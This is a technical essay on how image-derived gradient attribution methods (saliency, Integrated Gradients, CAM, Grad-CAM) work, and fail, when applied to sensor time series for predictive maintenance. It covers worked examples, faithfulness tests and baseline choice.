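# Gradient-based visual explanations for sensor time series in predictive maintenance: what carries over from images and what does not

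## What is being predicted, and what should an explanation tell a maintenance engineer?

Predictive maintenance uses sensor data to detect, diagnose or forecast a machine's faults so that it can be repaired before it fails. Two older approaches are still common: reactive maintenance, which waits until something breaks, and preventive maintenance, which replaces parts at fixed intervals based on their average lifetime and so discards many that could have lasted longer. Predictive maintenance tries to judge the condition of the individual machine. Often a neural network now does this, taking in vibration, temperature or pressure readings and producing an alarm, the name of a fault or an estimate of the time left before failure. The network computes this output in millions of arithmetic steps, from which an engineer can't get a usable reason for the result.

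Gradient-based visual explanations are heatmaps intended to explain a neural network's output. They are laid over the input and colour each part according to how strongly it influenced that output. The underlying set of scores is called an attribution map, or "map" for short. Researchers developed these methods for image classifiers, and for years most of the work was on images, as Shickel and Rashidi (2020) observed in *Sequential Interpretability*, a review of the few methods then available for text and time series. Engineers now apply the same methods to machine recordings, colouring instants in time instead of pixels. Whether the maps still work as explanations depends partly on the mathematics and at least as much on what the person looking at them needs to find out.

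### Three tasks

Detection determines whether anything is wrong, and diagnosis determines which fault it is. Both are classification tasks because the network chooses from a fixed list of answers. Prognosis is a regression task because it estimates a number, the machine's remaining useful life (RUL), in hours or operating cycles. *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (Pashami, Nowaczyk and colleagues, 2023) divides diagnosis further into isolation, which finds the faulty component, and identification, which estimates how bad the damage is, such as the size of a crack or leak. In the workflow that *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)* (Hamilton and Ali, 2025) assembles from earlier reviews, detection comes first and triggers the RUL estimate, which is then used to schedule repairs.

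With real machines the tasks overlap, because nobody flies an aircraft until a part fails just to record the data. *A Large-Scale Annotated Multivariate Time Series Aviation Maintenance Dataset from the NGAFID* (Yang and Desell, 2022) contains 28,935 flights by a flight school's fleet of Cessna 172s, recorded around 2,111 unplanned repairs. Its benchmark reduces remaining life to whether the part has more than two days left. Flights in the two days before a repair count as faulty, and flights in the two days after it count as healthy. *Pneuma* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for airliners, using records of the bleed air system, which takes compressed air from the engines and regulates its pressure and temperature. It labels the 100 flights before a documented fault "warning" and counts flights as healthy only if they are at least 500 flights before any fault.

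Because of this labelling, a high "fault" score from such a network means that the flight resembles flights that came shortly before a repair. The resemblance may come from the worn part, but it may also come from the season, the pilot or the route, in which case an accurate explanation would have to identify that factor.

The predictions are also often wrong. On all 36 fault types in the Cessna data, the best detector tested in *A Heterogeneous Long-Micro Scale Cascading Architecture for General Aviation Health Management* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) classified 77% of flights correctly, and the best network for naming the fault was 60% accurate. On the easier 19-type subset, *LiteInception* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reached 82% for detection and 77% for naming. If a mechanic opened the map for every LiteInception prediction, about one in five would explain a wrong answer.

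### The window

For all three tasks, the network receives a window, which is a stretch of recording arranged as a table with *T* rows, one per time step, and *C* columns, one per channel. A time step is one sampling instant, and a channel is one sensor's series. The window's shape varies widely from one machine to the next.

Bearings, the rings of rolling balls that support a rotating shaft, are at one extreme. *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?* (Decker, Lebacher and Tresp, 2023) uses single-channel vibration data recorded 64,000 times a second and cut into windows of 16,000 time steps, or a quarter of a second. In the Cessna data, 23 sensors each give one reading a second. Chen and colleagues stretch or squeeze every flight to 2,048 time steps, which makes a table of 47,104 numbers. The average flight lasts a little over an hour, so one row covers about two seconds. Wei and colleagues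 keep 15 of the 23 channels. Studies of simulated turbofan engines use windows of around 20 channels, and the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant used as a standard test, has 53 variables.

A window of sensor data is a rectangular grid of numbers, like an image, but its neighbours are meaningful only along time. In a photograph, neighbours in either direction are neighbours in the scene. In a window, oil temperature sits beside oil pressure only because someone listed the columns in that order, and shuffling them would lose no information. The columns also have different units, such as volts, degrees and revolutions per minute. With one vibration channel, the useful information is all in the shape and rhythm of a single trace, while with 53 slowly varying process variables, much of it may be in how they move relative to one another.

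### What the network computes

The last layer of a classifier outputs one number per class, the class score, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. A final step usually converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. An explanation method starts from one of these scores or probabilities and works back towards the input. A network that predicts remaining life outputs a single number, and the same methods can start from that.

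Many of these networks are convolutional. *An Intelligent Fault Diagnosis Method for General Aviation Aircraft* (2026) describes a compact one that takes windows of 1,500 time steps, or 30 seconds, and assigns each to one of 20 classes. Its basic part is the filter, a pattern of weights seven time steps long. The filter slides along the window, and at each position it multiplies the readings beneath it by its weights and adds up the products, so the result is large where the recording resembles the pattern. The results, in time order, form the filter's feature map. The first layer has 64 filters and so produces 64 feature maps. A second layer of 128 filters slides over those maps, and a third layer of 256 filters slides over the second layer's maps, so later filters can respond to longer and more complicated shapes. The network then averages each of the last 256 maps over time and computes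 the 20 class scores from the averages. An image network does the same with small square filters that slide in two directions.

A recurrent network processes the window one time step at a time, without sliding filters. It keeps a running summary, a list of numbers that it recalculates at each step from the new readings and the previous summary. The prediction comes from the final summary or from all the summaries together.

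The gradient applies to both designs. It is the set of derivatives of one output, such as a class score, with respect to every input value. Each derivative measures how fast the score would change if one reading rose slightly while the others stayed fixed. If the score were 3*a* − 2*b*, the gradient would be 3 for reading *a* and −2 for reading *b*. In a real network the values differ from one window to the next, and software computes all of them in a single backward pass. The gradient of one score has the same shape as the window, with one number per time step and channel, so it can be shown as a heatmap.

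### When, which sensor, and what mechanism

After an alarm, maintenance staff want an attribution map to show "which sensor" and "which time segment", according to Wei and colleagues, who apply four attribution methods from image work to the Cessna recordings to get both. *Towards Interpretable Damage Detection based on Aerodynamic Pressure Measurements* (2026) presents such a map for a network that classifies structural damage from surface pressures. The map covers 1.5 seconds and 37 pressure sensors, and three neighbouring sensors, numbers 14 to 16, dominate it. This answers "which sensor" fairly clearly but leaves open what about those three pressures indicates damage.

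The engineer's third question is what physical mechanism inside the machine is producing the evidence. Identifying a moment or a sensor is often not enough to answer it. When the outer ring of a bearing is cracked, the balls strike the crack at a regular rate, and an engineer can use that rate to locate the crack. The evidence is the time between impacts, which no single impact can show. In the Cessna data, Chen and colleagues connect a cracked baffle (a plate that guides cooling air) with oil and exhaust temperatures rising and falling together, when they normally vary independently. Each temperature might look normal alone. Lin and colleagues similarly say that early faults in airliners rarely produce an isolated spike in one sensor, and instead appear as slight shifts, delayed responses and disagreement between sensors.

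Pashami and colleagues argue that maintenance staff need explanations to locate and characterise a fault, foresee its consequences, plan the repair, and learn why it occurred so that the design or operation can improve. Feature importance scores, which include attribution maps, are by far the most popular kind of explanation, but in their view these scores meet none of the four needs. That seems too strong for the first need, since a map that reliably picked out one cylinder's temperature probe would shorten the search for the fault. Their criticism looks right for the other three, because consequences, repairs and causes all depend on the fault's mechanism.

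### Faithful maps and plausible maps

All of this assumes that the map is correct, which can mean two things that are easy to confuse. Faithfulness is how well the map reflects what the model used, and plausibility is how well it agrees with what an expert expects. Faithfulness is harder to define, and *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), a paper on language models that cite documents, notes that it still has no universally accepted formal definition.

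An explanation can be plausible without being faithful to the model. In an example from Pashami and colleagues, a factory collects a year of data in which a certain fault happened to occur only in winter. A network trained on the data can score well by relying on the outside temperature, but it will then miss the same fault in summer. Suppose a map for one of the network's winter alarms highlights a slow rise in bearing temperature just before the alarm. An engineer would accept this explanation because failing bearings do heat up, but it is unfaithful because the network relied on the outside temperature. A faithful map would have highlighted the outside temperature and seemed implausible, but it would have been far more useful because somebody would have asked what was wrong with the model.

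An expert's approval is weak evidence that a map is faithful. A good model should use sensible evidence, so a faithful map of it should look sensible to an expert. But this assumes that the model is good, which is usually what the engineer wanted to check.

### Why heatmaps persuade on photographs

When an attribution map highlights part of a photograph, the viewer does much of the explaining. If the map highlights an animal's striped flank and the network classifies the animal as a zebra, the map supplies only a location. The viewer recognizes the stripes, knows that zebras have them, and infers that the network probably used them. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which examines explanations of image networks, describes this limit as showing "where" but not "what", so people who cannot work out for themselves what matters in the highlighted region gain little. On tasks where the highlighted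 regions of different classes looked alike, the maps did not help people, however faithful they were.

Even with images, a viewer can't judge by eye whether a map is faithful to the model. A map for a sign-language classifier that covers the signer's fingers looks convincing, yet *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) still checks it by deleting the highlighted pixels and measuring the drop in the prediction. Viewers can, however, spot gross errors, such as a highlight on the wallpaper.

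A raw vibration trace offers no such check. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Bearing Fault Detection with Vibration Concepts*, Decker, Lebacher and Tresp (2023) contrast it with the zebra. One can ask whether stripes matter to an image network, but scores on individual vibration readings give no reason that general. In their other bearing study of the same year, they call such maps "incomprehensible". Engineers who diagnose bearings by hand transform the signal first. Slower signals can be just as hard to interpret. Yang and Desell plotted exhaust temperatures from two Cessna flights, one before and one after the repair of an intake gasket. The curves are largely similar, and the differences may be due to a different flight plan. They judged that even someone with domain knowledge could tell from such traces only that a problem had occurred, not that one was coming.

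Some time series have recognisable parts. A heartbeat on an electrocardiogram, for example, consists of named waves, which cardiologists read one by one. In *GRAIL*, Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue that telling a cardiologist "sample 137 was important" conveys little until the cardiologist knows which wave the sample belongs to, and their method scores whole waves. They tested it on heartbeat recordings in which specialists had marked the waves, and on two industrial sensor datasets that had no such markings.

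*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much incorrect explanations impair people's ability to predict an AI's answers. The researchers showed 200 people synthetic curves of 200 time steps, each a random wander with a small peak or valley added somewhere. A simulated AI classified each curve as having a peak or a valley, and a heatmap highlighted where to look. For some groups, the researchers shifted the highlight sideways so that it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the true spot, without changing its colour or smoothness. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants had to predict the AI's answer, where guessing would score about 50%. They averaged 69% with a perfect highlight and 62.5% at 85% overlap, though that difference was inconclusive. At 70% and 55% overlap, they averaged 54% and 52.5%.

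The result for the perfect highlight is more troubling, because only 14 of the 51 people in that group could afterwards name the pattern that decided the answer, although the map had marked it every time. The participants were not engineers, and the researchers chose a task where prior knowledge would not help, so the figures cannot be applied directly to a technician who has spent years with one type of pump. They do fit the zebra example, in which the map shows a location and the person has to recognise what is there.

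Much of what makes heatmaps convincing on images is missing from machine recordings, and a misplaced map looks as good as a correct one. An engineer wants to know when the evidence occurred, which sensor recorded it and what mechanism it points to. Which of these can a method built for images provide?

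## How do the image methods work when time steps replace pixels?

Four methods recur in work on sensor recordings: gradient saliency, Integrated Gradients, class activation mapping (CAM) and Grad-CAM. Researchers published them between 2013 and 2017 and tested them on photographs, sometimes alongside other data, but none of the formulas requires an image as input. Gradient saliency and Integrated Gradients need only a model whose output has a derivative with respect to each input value. CAM and Grad-CAM need a convolutional layer, whose filters can slide along time as easily as across a photograph.

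In the formulas, $x_{t,c}$ is the reading of channel *c* at time step *t*, and $S$ is the output to be explained, either the score of a fault class or a predicted remaining life.

### Gradient saliency

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with the simplest case, a class score that is a weighted sum of the pixels. There, the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but close to any one input it behaves roughly like one, just as a short piece of a curve is nearly straight. The weights of this local approximation are the derivatives of the score, so the map is

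$$M_{t,c} = \left|\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{t,c}}\right|$$

A pixel in a colour photograph has three derivatives, one each for red, green and blue, and Simonyan and colleagues kept only the largest. Doing the same across the channels of a sensor window leaves one score per time step, which no longer shows which sensor it came from, but this step is optional. Simonyan and colleagues credited an earlier use of the derivative to work on Bayesian classifiers. Shickel and Rashidi collected early uses on sequences, including one team that applied it to time series and another that applied it to DNA sequences.

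The size of each derivative depends on the units of its reading. Photographs don't have this problem because red, green and blue share one scale. In a raw window, one derivative is in score per degree and the next in score per revolution per minute. Recording a temperature in thousandths of a degree instead of degrees makes its derivatives a thousand times smaller, although the machine and the prediction are unchanged. Engineers usually rescale each channel by its own average and spread before training, so the derivative measures the effect of a typical variation in that channel. Shickel and Rashidi describe another option, multiplying each derivative by the reading itself. This cancels the units, but a reading of zero is then assigned zero importance, however informative it was.

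### Where the gradient is nearly zero

A confident prediction can have almost no gradient. Take a network with two classes, healthy and faulty, and let $p$ be the probability of a fault after the softmax, the final step that turns scores into probabilities. If $d$ is the fault score minus the healthy score, then

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_{t,c}} = p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial x_{t,c}}$$

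The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the network is undecided, about 0.01 at a probability of 99%, and about 0.0001 at 99.99%. With the same derivatives, the map values for the most confident alarm are therefore 2,500 times smaller than those for the undecided case. The factor is the same for every reading in a window, so the pattern within that window stays visible if the software rescales each map to its own maximum. But comparing or averaging maps across windows is badly misleading, because the undecided cases outweigh the clear ones.

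The usual remedy is to take the derivative of the class score before the softmax, as Simonyan and colleagues did. But a reading that raises the scores of all 20 faults equally then stands out in every fault's map, even though it doesn't change their probabilities relative to one another. If the mechanic wants to know why the network chose one fault over another, it is better to take the derivative of the difference between the two scores, which is just as easy.

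Using the score doesn't help when the flat stretch is inside the network. Most convolutional networks contain ReLUs (rectified linear units), which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, gave a tiny example with a single ReLU:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$$

Suppose $x$ is a scaled bearing temperature and $f$ is an alarm output that depends only on $x$. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the bearing is hot and the alarm is at its maximum, but the gradient is zero. This gradient is correct, because a slightly hotter or cooler bearing would not change the output, but it does not explain why the alarm went off.

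### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' solution was to collect gradients on the way up, before the output flattens. The user chooses a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for "no information", and moves in a straight line from it to the real window:

$$\mathrm{IG}_{t,c} = (x_{t,c} - x'_{t,c}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_{t,c}}\, d\alpha$$

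In practice, the software builds a series of blends between the baseline and the window and computes the gradient for each blend. For each reading, it averages the gradients and multiplies the average by the difference between the reading and its baseline value. In the bearing example, the baseline is 0 and the reading is 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by 2 gives 1, which is the whole rise in the output.

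The attributions always add up to the output for the window minus the output for the baseline. This property, called completeness, provides a check on the arithmetic. In the bearing example, 20 evenly spaced blends give a total of 0.9 and 200 give 0.99, against a true value of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues found that between 20 and 300 blends usually brought the total to within 5%, though a recurrent translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Passing the check shows that the sum has converged, but not that the baseline was sensible. For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues used a black image as the baseline, but a machine has no obvious equivalent, since zero oil pressure is an emergency rather than an absence of information.

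Methods that satisfy completeness can also divide the credit differently. Suppose the output is the smaller of two readings, the readings are 1 and 3, and both baselines are 0. Integrated Gradients assigns all the credit to the first reading. Another method averages each reading's effect over every order in which the readings could switch from baseline to real value, and gives each half the credit. Both methods come from economists' work on sharing costs, and in both the credits add up to 1, as completeness requires. Sundararajan and colleagues reasonably called preferring one answer "somewhat subjective". The choice of method may therefore determine which of two sensors an engineer inspects.

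Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) defended integrated gradients by listing properties that any attribution should have and arguing that no other method of its type had them all. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and gives four sets of conditions under which the method is unique. One condition is that an input the function ignores must receive a score of zero. Such conditions treat each input as a separate variable, which is why the method worked on the words and molecules in the original tests as well as on photographs. They ignore the order of time steps, so they don't guarantee that scores on single vibration readings will mean anything to a person.

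### Early time steps in recurrent networks

In a recurrent network, the gradient has a further weakness that depends on where in the window the evidence lies. If $h_t$ is the running summary after step *t* and the prediction comes from the last one, $h_T$, the influence of an early reading has to pass through every later update:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial S}{\partial h_T}\cdot\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_{T-1}}\cdots\frac{\partial h_{t+1}}{\partial h_t}\cdot\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}$$

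If each middle factor shrinks the gradient to 0.9 of its size, about 35% is left after 10 steps and less than 0.003% after 100. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), a widely used recurrent network, was meant to reduce this fading. It has gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that control what enters its memory, what stays and what comes out. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) worked through the derivative in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* and found that, over long distances, each factor is roughly the forget gate times two other terms, all at most 1. The gates slow the fading enough for the network to learn from longer sequences, but not enough to keep distant time steps visible in the map.

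They tested this on artificial recordings of 100 channels and 100 time steps, filled with random noise. They added 1 to a known block of channels and time steps for one class and subtracted 1 for the other, so only the block separated the classes. With the block in the middle of the window, from step 30 to step 70, the LSTM classified 98.6% of cases correctly. It must have used the block, yet the overlap between its gradient map and the block was 0.000 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the block in the last 30 steps, accuracy was 100% and the overlap was still only 0.019. The result with the block at the start is less informative, because the LSTM was right just 53% of the time and there was little for a map to show.

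Fading gradients are a particular problem in maintenance because the resulting maps look reasonable. Engineers expect the signs of a failing part to grow stronger towards the end, and a map from an LSTM will tend to be brightest there whether or not the network relied on those steps. The map may therefore match an engineer's expectations only because gradients shrink as the chain rule carries them back through time.

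To fix this, Ismail and colleagues fed the LSTM, at each time step, a learned weighted mixture of all the readings so far, which gives the gradient a short path back to the early ones. Accuracy rose to 100% wherever the block lay, and the overlap rose to between 0.10 and 0.12, which is a real improvement but still modest. The fix requires training a different network, so it can't explain the alarms of an LSTM already installed in a plant. They tested only the plain gradient, as a stand-in for the more elaborate methods, so their results don't show how much Integrated Gradients would be affected.

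### CAM

A convolutional network that averages its feature maps over time treats early and late positions alike, and this is the design that CAM relies on. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, noticed that in such a network the class score is already a sum over locations. Let $A_k(u)$ be the value of the *k*-th feature map of the last convolutional layer at position *u*, with *U* positions in all, and let $w_k$ be the weight that connects the average of that map to the class. Leaving out a constant,

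$$S = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{1}{U}\sum_u A_k(u) = \frac{1}{U}\sum_u M(u), \qquad M(u) = \sum_k w_k A_k(u)$$

$M$ is the class activation map. The method consists only of swapping the order of the two sums. The average of the map equals the score, so the map accounts for the last layer exactly. Zhou and colleagues noted that the method also works for regression, which includes predicting remaining life.

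*Time Series Classification from Scratch with Deep Neural Networks* (Wang, Yan and Oates, 2016) applied class activation mapping to time series by dropping one of the two image coordinates. On a test set with three kinds of curve, the map for one kind peaked at a sharp drop, and the map for another covered a long plateau. The map is a single series, as the review *Deep learning for time series classification* (2018) points out, so it has one value per time step however many sensors feed the network.

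Household electricity meters provide an independent record of where the evidence was, which the curves in these examples lack. In *Few Labels are all you need*, Petralia, Boniol and colleagues (2025) trained several convolutional networks to recognise whether an appliance such as a dishwasher had run at some point in a long stretch of total consumption, using labels that gave no times. They then combined the networks' CAMs, processed the result to estimate when the appliance ran, and checked the estimates against meters on the appliance itself. The method was up to twice as accurate as others trained with the same number of labels. This is good evidence that CAM can locate events in time, but a dishwasher adds its power to the total while it runs, whereas a worn part may never produce an event with such a clear beginning and end.

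### Grad-CAM by hand

CAM works only if the network goes straight from averaged feature maps to its output. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed this restriction by getting the weights from gradients. The steps are the same along time as across an image:

1. Run the window through the network and store the feature maps of one convolutional layer.
2. Compute the derivative of $S$ with respect to every value in those maps.
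3. Average the derivatives over time within each map, which gives one weight per map: $\alpha_k = \frac{1}{U}\sum_u \partial S/\partial A_k(u)$.
4. Add up the feature maps using these weights, and set negative results to zero: $L(u) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\sum_k \alpha_k A_k(u)\big)$.

Suppose a layer has two feature maps with four positions each, (0, 2, 4, 0) and (3, 1, 0, 1), and the derivatives average 0.5 for the first map and −0.25 for the second.

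| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First feature map | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Second feature map | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 × first | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| −0.25 × second | −0.75 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Sum | −0.75 | 0.75 | 2 | −0.25 |
| After ReLU | 0 | 0.75 | 2 | 0 |

The map is brightest at position 3, where the first filter responded strongly and the second not at all.

If the network in the same example averaged its feature maps and had output weights of 2 and −1, each derivative would be the output weight divided by the four positions, which again gives 0.5 and −0.25. CAM would produce (−3, 3, 8, −1), which is four times the "Sum" row. Selvaraju and colleagues proved that Grad-CAM before the ReLU equals CAM up to a constant factor for every network of this type. The "Sum" row adds up to the class score, which would be 1.75 here. After the ReLU it adds up to 2.75, so the finished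 heatmap no longer adds up to the score.

Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU to Grad-CAM because negative regions of a photograph probably belong to some other object, and without it the error in locating objects rose from 60% to 75%. That reason does not apply to a sensor window, which contains no other object. Position 1 counted against the fault, and a mechanic might like to know that this part of the flight looked healthy. When the model predicts remaining life, the loss could be serious, because evidence of wear lowers the prediction and the ReLU removes whatever lowers it. Reversing the sign of the gradients, which Selvaraju and colleagues did for a different purpose, keeps the evidence that lowers the prediction and removes the rest.

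Averaging the derivatives in step 3 can also discard a useful feature map. For example, a network might raise an alarm when vibration is low early in the window and high late in it. For a feature map that tracks vibration level, the derivatives might be −1, −1, 1 and 1. Their average is zero, so Grad-CAM gives that feature map zero weight, even though the alarm depends on it. This cancellation can't happen in a CAM-style network, where the derivatives within a feature map are all equal.

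### How sharp a map can be

If the example layer is in a network with a window of 16 time steps, each of the four positions covers four steps. Software usually interpolates between the four values, bilinearly in an image and linearly along time. With each value placed at the centre of its four steps, the result is 0, 0, 0.09, 0.28, 0.47, 0.66, 0.91, 1.22, 1.53, 1.84, 1.75, 1.25, 0.75, 0.25, 0, 0.

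The list contains only four numbers' worth of information, although it looks more detailed. The apparent peak at step 10 comes from how the line was drawn. Copying each value four times would be just as legitimate and would give steps 9 to 12 the same colour.

Pooling and striding shorten a network's layers. Pooling replaces each group of neighbouring values with their maximum or average, and striding moves the filter several steps at a time. With maximum pooling, a spike at step 10 and the same spike at step 11 can leave identical values in the layer. The rest of the network then produces the same output for both spikes, and any method that reads only that layer produces the same explanation.

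Each value also has a receptive field, the stretch of input that can affect it. Suppose the example network applies a filter five steps long, pools in pairs, and then repeats both operations. The four positions are four steps apart, but each one depends on up to 16 consecutive steps. Position 3, drawn over steps 9 to 12, depends on everything from step 3 to the end of the window. A narrow highlight in a deep layer may therefore reflect input from several steps to either side.

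Avoiding pooling solves the first problem but not the second. Wang and colleagues used three layers with filters of 8, 5 and 3 steps, without pooling or striding, so their map is as long as the input. Each value still depends on 8 + 4 + 2 = 14 time steps. Those steps last about a fifth of a millisecond in bearing vibration data sampled 64,000 times a second, and nearly half a minute in Cessna flight data compressed to one row every two seconds.

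An earlier layer has more closely spaced positions and smaller receptive fields, but when Selvaraju and colleagues computed maps for photographs at progressively earlier layers, the maps became steadily worse at locating the animal. Early filters respond to small local features such as edges, which occur all over a picture, and only the later layers combine them into something specific to the class. In a vibration trace, the equivalent of an edge is a single upward swing, which a healthy bearing produces as readily as a damaged one.

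The other way to get a sharper map is to change the network. Zhou and colleagues removed some late layers from an image network, so that its last feature maps had 14 × 14 positions instead of 7 × 7, and added one new convolutional layer. The error in locating objects fell from 49% to 43%, while the error in naming them rose from 11% to 13%. A similar change in a maintenance system would make diagnoses slightly worse but place highlights better. That might be reasonable if an engineer inspects every alarm, but not if alarms ground aircraft automatically.

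### What convolution assumes about the window

A filter of length *K* that slides along time computes

$$A(t) = \sum_{j=0}^{K-1}\sum_{c} W_{j,c}\; x_{t+j,\,c}$$

The weights $W$ are the same at every *t*, so if a pattern occurs 50 steps later, the response also occurs 50 steps later and is otherwise identical, apart from small effects of pooling and of the window's edges. Sharing weights assumes that a pattern has the same meaning wherever it occurs. This is as reasonable for most recordings as for photographs, since a damaged bearing makes the same knock wherever the window starts. It is less safe when timing matters, as in a recording of a whole flight, where a hot cylinder during the climb may call for a different conclusion than one during the descent. A network that averages over all positions has trouble distinguishing the two.

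Neighbouring sensor columns, unlike neighbouring pixels, need not be related. A one-dimensional convolution over time gives each sensor channel its own weights and sums the results, so reordering the columns along with their weights changes nothing. This suits a sensor table, but it merges the sensors in the first feature map, so a map from that layer or any later one cannot show which sensor mattered. If the network instead treats the window as an image and slides small square filters over it, each filter mixes whichever sensors happen to be adjacent. A different column order would then change both the patterns the network learns and where the highlights fall.

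Assaf and Schumann (2019), in *Explainable Deep Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series Predictions*, designed a network around this difference to apply Grad-CAM to multi-sensor data. In the first stage, each filter covers several time steps of one channel, so it doesn't mix neighbouring channels. In the second, each filter covers all the channels at once. They computed a Grad-CAM map from each stage. The first map has a score for each channel at each time step, and the second has one score per time step for all the channels jointly.

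The data were four-day stretches of hourly weather and sensor readings from solar power plants, in nine channels, and the network had to predict which of six bands the average output would fall into. It was right 86% of the time, compared with 87% for an ordinary one-dimensional network and 83% for a two-dimensional one. Producing the extra map therefore barely reduced accuracy, though one dataset isn't enough to establish this. The researchers judged the maps by whether the highlighted weather made sense, which is a test of plausibility.

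### What each kind of map can support

| Method | Requires | Gives a score to | A high score means | It can't show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | a differentiable model | every time step and channel | a small change here would move the output most | what produced an output that has levelled off |
| Integrated Gradients | a differentiable model and a baseline | every time step and channel | this reading's departure from the baseline accounts for a large share of the output | an answer independent of the baseline |
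| CAM | feature maps averaged just before the output | every position in the last layer | patterns around here raised the class score | which sensor, or anything finer than the layer |
| Grad-CAM | any convolutional layer with a path to the output | every position in that layer | patterns around here would raise the output, going by averaged gradients | evidence against the prediction, once the ReLU has removed it |

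Software commonly rescales each finished map to run from 0 to 1, as *Saliency Map-Guided Knowledge Discovery for Subclass Identification with LLM-Based Symbolic Approximations* (Bohne, Windler and Atzmueller, 2025) does for sensor signals. The strongest score in every window is then equally red, however strong or weak the evidence was. Maintenance planners often want to know whether the evidence has grown, but they can't tell this from the colours of two maps made a week apart for the same pump. Keeping the unscaled values fixes this for CAM and Integrated Gradients, whose scores are in the units of the output.

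All four methods give each part of the window its own score, and none of them shows how the parts combined. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that they had not addressed interactions between inputs or the logic of the network. When a cracked baffle makes a Cessna's oil and exhaust temperatures rise and fall together, a good map from the first two methods might highlight both channels, but it would look much the same if each temperature had simply been too high.

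## How can anyone tell whether a map is right?

The four methods may give four different heatmaps for the same window. There is no record of what the network really used, but researchers can run the network again on altered inputs. They therefore test maps indirectly, by working out something that should happen if a map is faithful, such as a fall in the fault score when the highlighted readings are removed, and checking whether it does. Each test covers only one such consequence, so a map can pass one test and fail another.

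### Deletion and insertion

The most common test is deletion:

1. Rank the readings in a window by their scores in the map.
2. Replace the top few percent with a neutral value, usually zero.
3. Run the altered window through the network and note the probability of the class it originally predicted.
4. Replace the next few percent, and so on.

If a map is faithful, the probability should fall early in the deletion test, so a small area under the curve is good. Insertion starts from a blank window and restores the highest-scored readings first, so the probability should recover quickly if the map is good. Deletion measures whether the network needed the highlighted readings, and insertion measures whether they are enough by themselves. The two can disagree. For example, if either of two temperature probes can trigger an alarm, deleting one probe's readings changes nothing, but inserting them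 restores the alarm.

Almost any damage to a window lowers the probability, so a fall doesn't prove much unless there is something to compare it with. The degradation score runs the deletion twice, once with the highest-scored readings first and once with the lowest-scored first, and averages the gap over *m* steps:

$$\mathrm{DS} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(p_i^{\text{lowest first}} - p_i^{\text{highest first}}\right)$$

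If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 in the first run and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the second, the score is 0.47. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 means the ranking made no difference, and a negative score means the readings the map marked as unimportant mattered more.

Deleting many readings at once can make a good map score worse than a poor one, because contributions with opposite signs cancel out (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025, *TIMING*). Suppose four readings contribute +5, −5, +1 and +1 to the fault score. A map that ranks them correctly by size puts the first two at the top, but deleting both leaves the fault score unchanged. Deleting the last two, which a poor map might rank highest, lowers it by 2, so the poor map is rated better. *TIMING* instead deletes one reading at a time and adds up the sizes of the changes, which gives the good map 10 and the poor one 2.

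They tried this on hospital records, with a network that predicts whether a patient will die. When they deleted 10% of the points at once, Integrated Gradients with the signs dropped left 97.4% of the predictions unchanged (lower is better). One method designed for time series did better (93.0%), and two others did slightly worse (98.1% and 99.1%). On the cumulative measure, Integrated Gradients scored 0.34 and the three time-series methods scored 0.01 to 0.20. They acknowledge that the new measure also has a loophole, because a method can inflate its score by alternating positive and negative readings.

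### What counts as "no reading"

Deletion needs a value to put in place of each reading, and Integrated Gradients needs one as its baseline. A black pixel in a photograph at least looks empty, but zero in a standardised temperature channel, one rescaled by its own average and spread, is the average temperature. Setting a reading to zero to "delete" it therefore replaces it with a normal one.

*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) points out that Integrated Gradients multiplies a reading's difference from its baseline by an averaged gradient, so a reading that equals its baseline scores zero whatever the gradients are. Suppose an oil temperature probe sticks at exactly its average reading. A real temperature always varies a little, so a network could learn to raise an alarm when the variation stops. If the data are standardized so that the average is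 zero, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline would score every time step of that channel at zero, even if the alarm depended on nothing else.

In a toy model, each time step adds $-x^2$ to the alarm score, so the score is highest when the channel doesn't move. If the reading is 0, the attribution is 0 with a baseline of 0, but 1 with a baseline from a healthy recording, one unit above or below the average. The all-zero baseline was supposed to represent "no information", but it is identical to a recording of a frozen sensor. A deletion test that replaces readings with zeros won't reveal the mistake, because it leaves the frozen readings unchanged and so appears to confirm that the channel was irrelevant.

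An average can also be a state that never occurs. For example, a pump that is always either idle or at full load never runs at its average load. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, a 2026 comparison of attribution methods, warns about this problem in high-dimensional systems.

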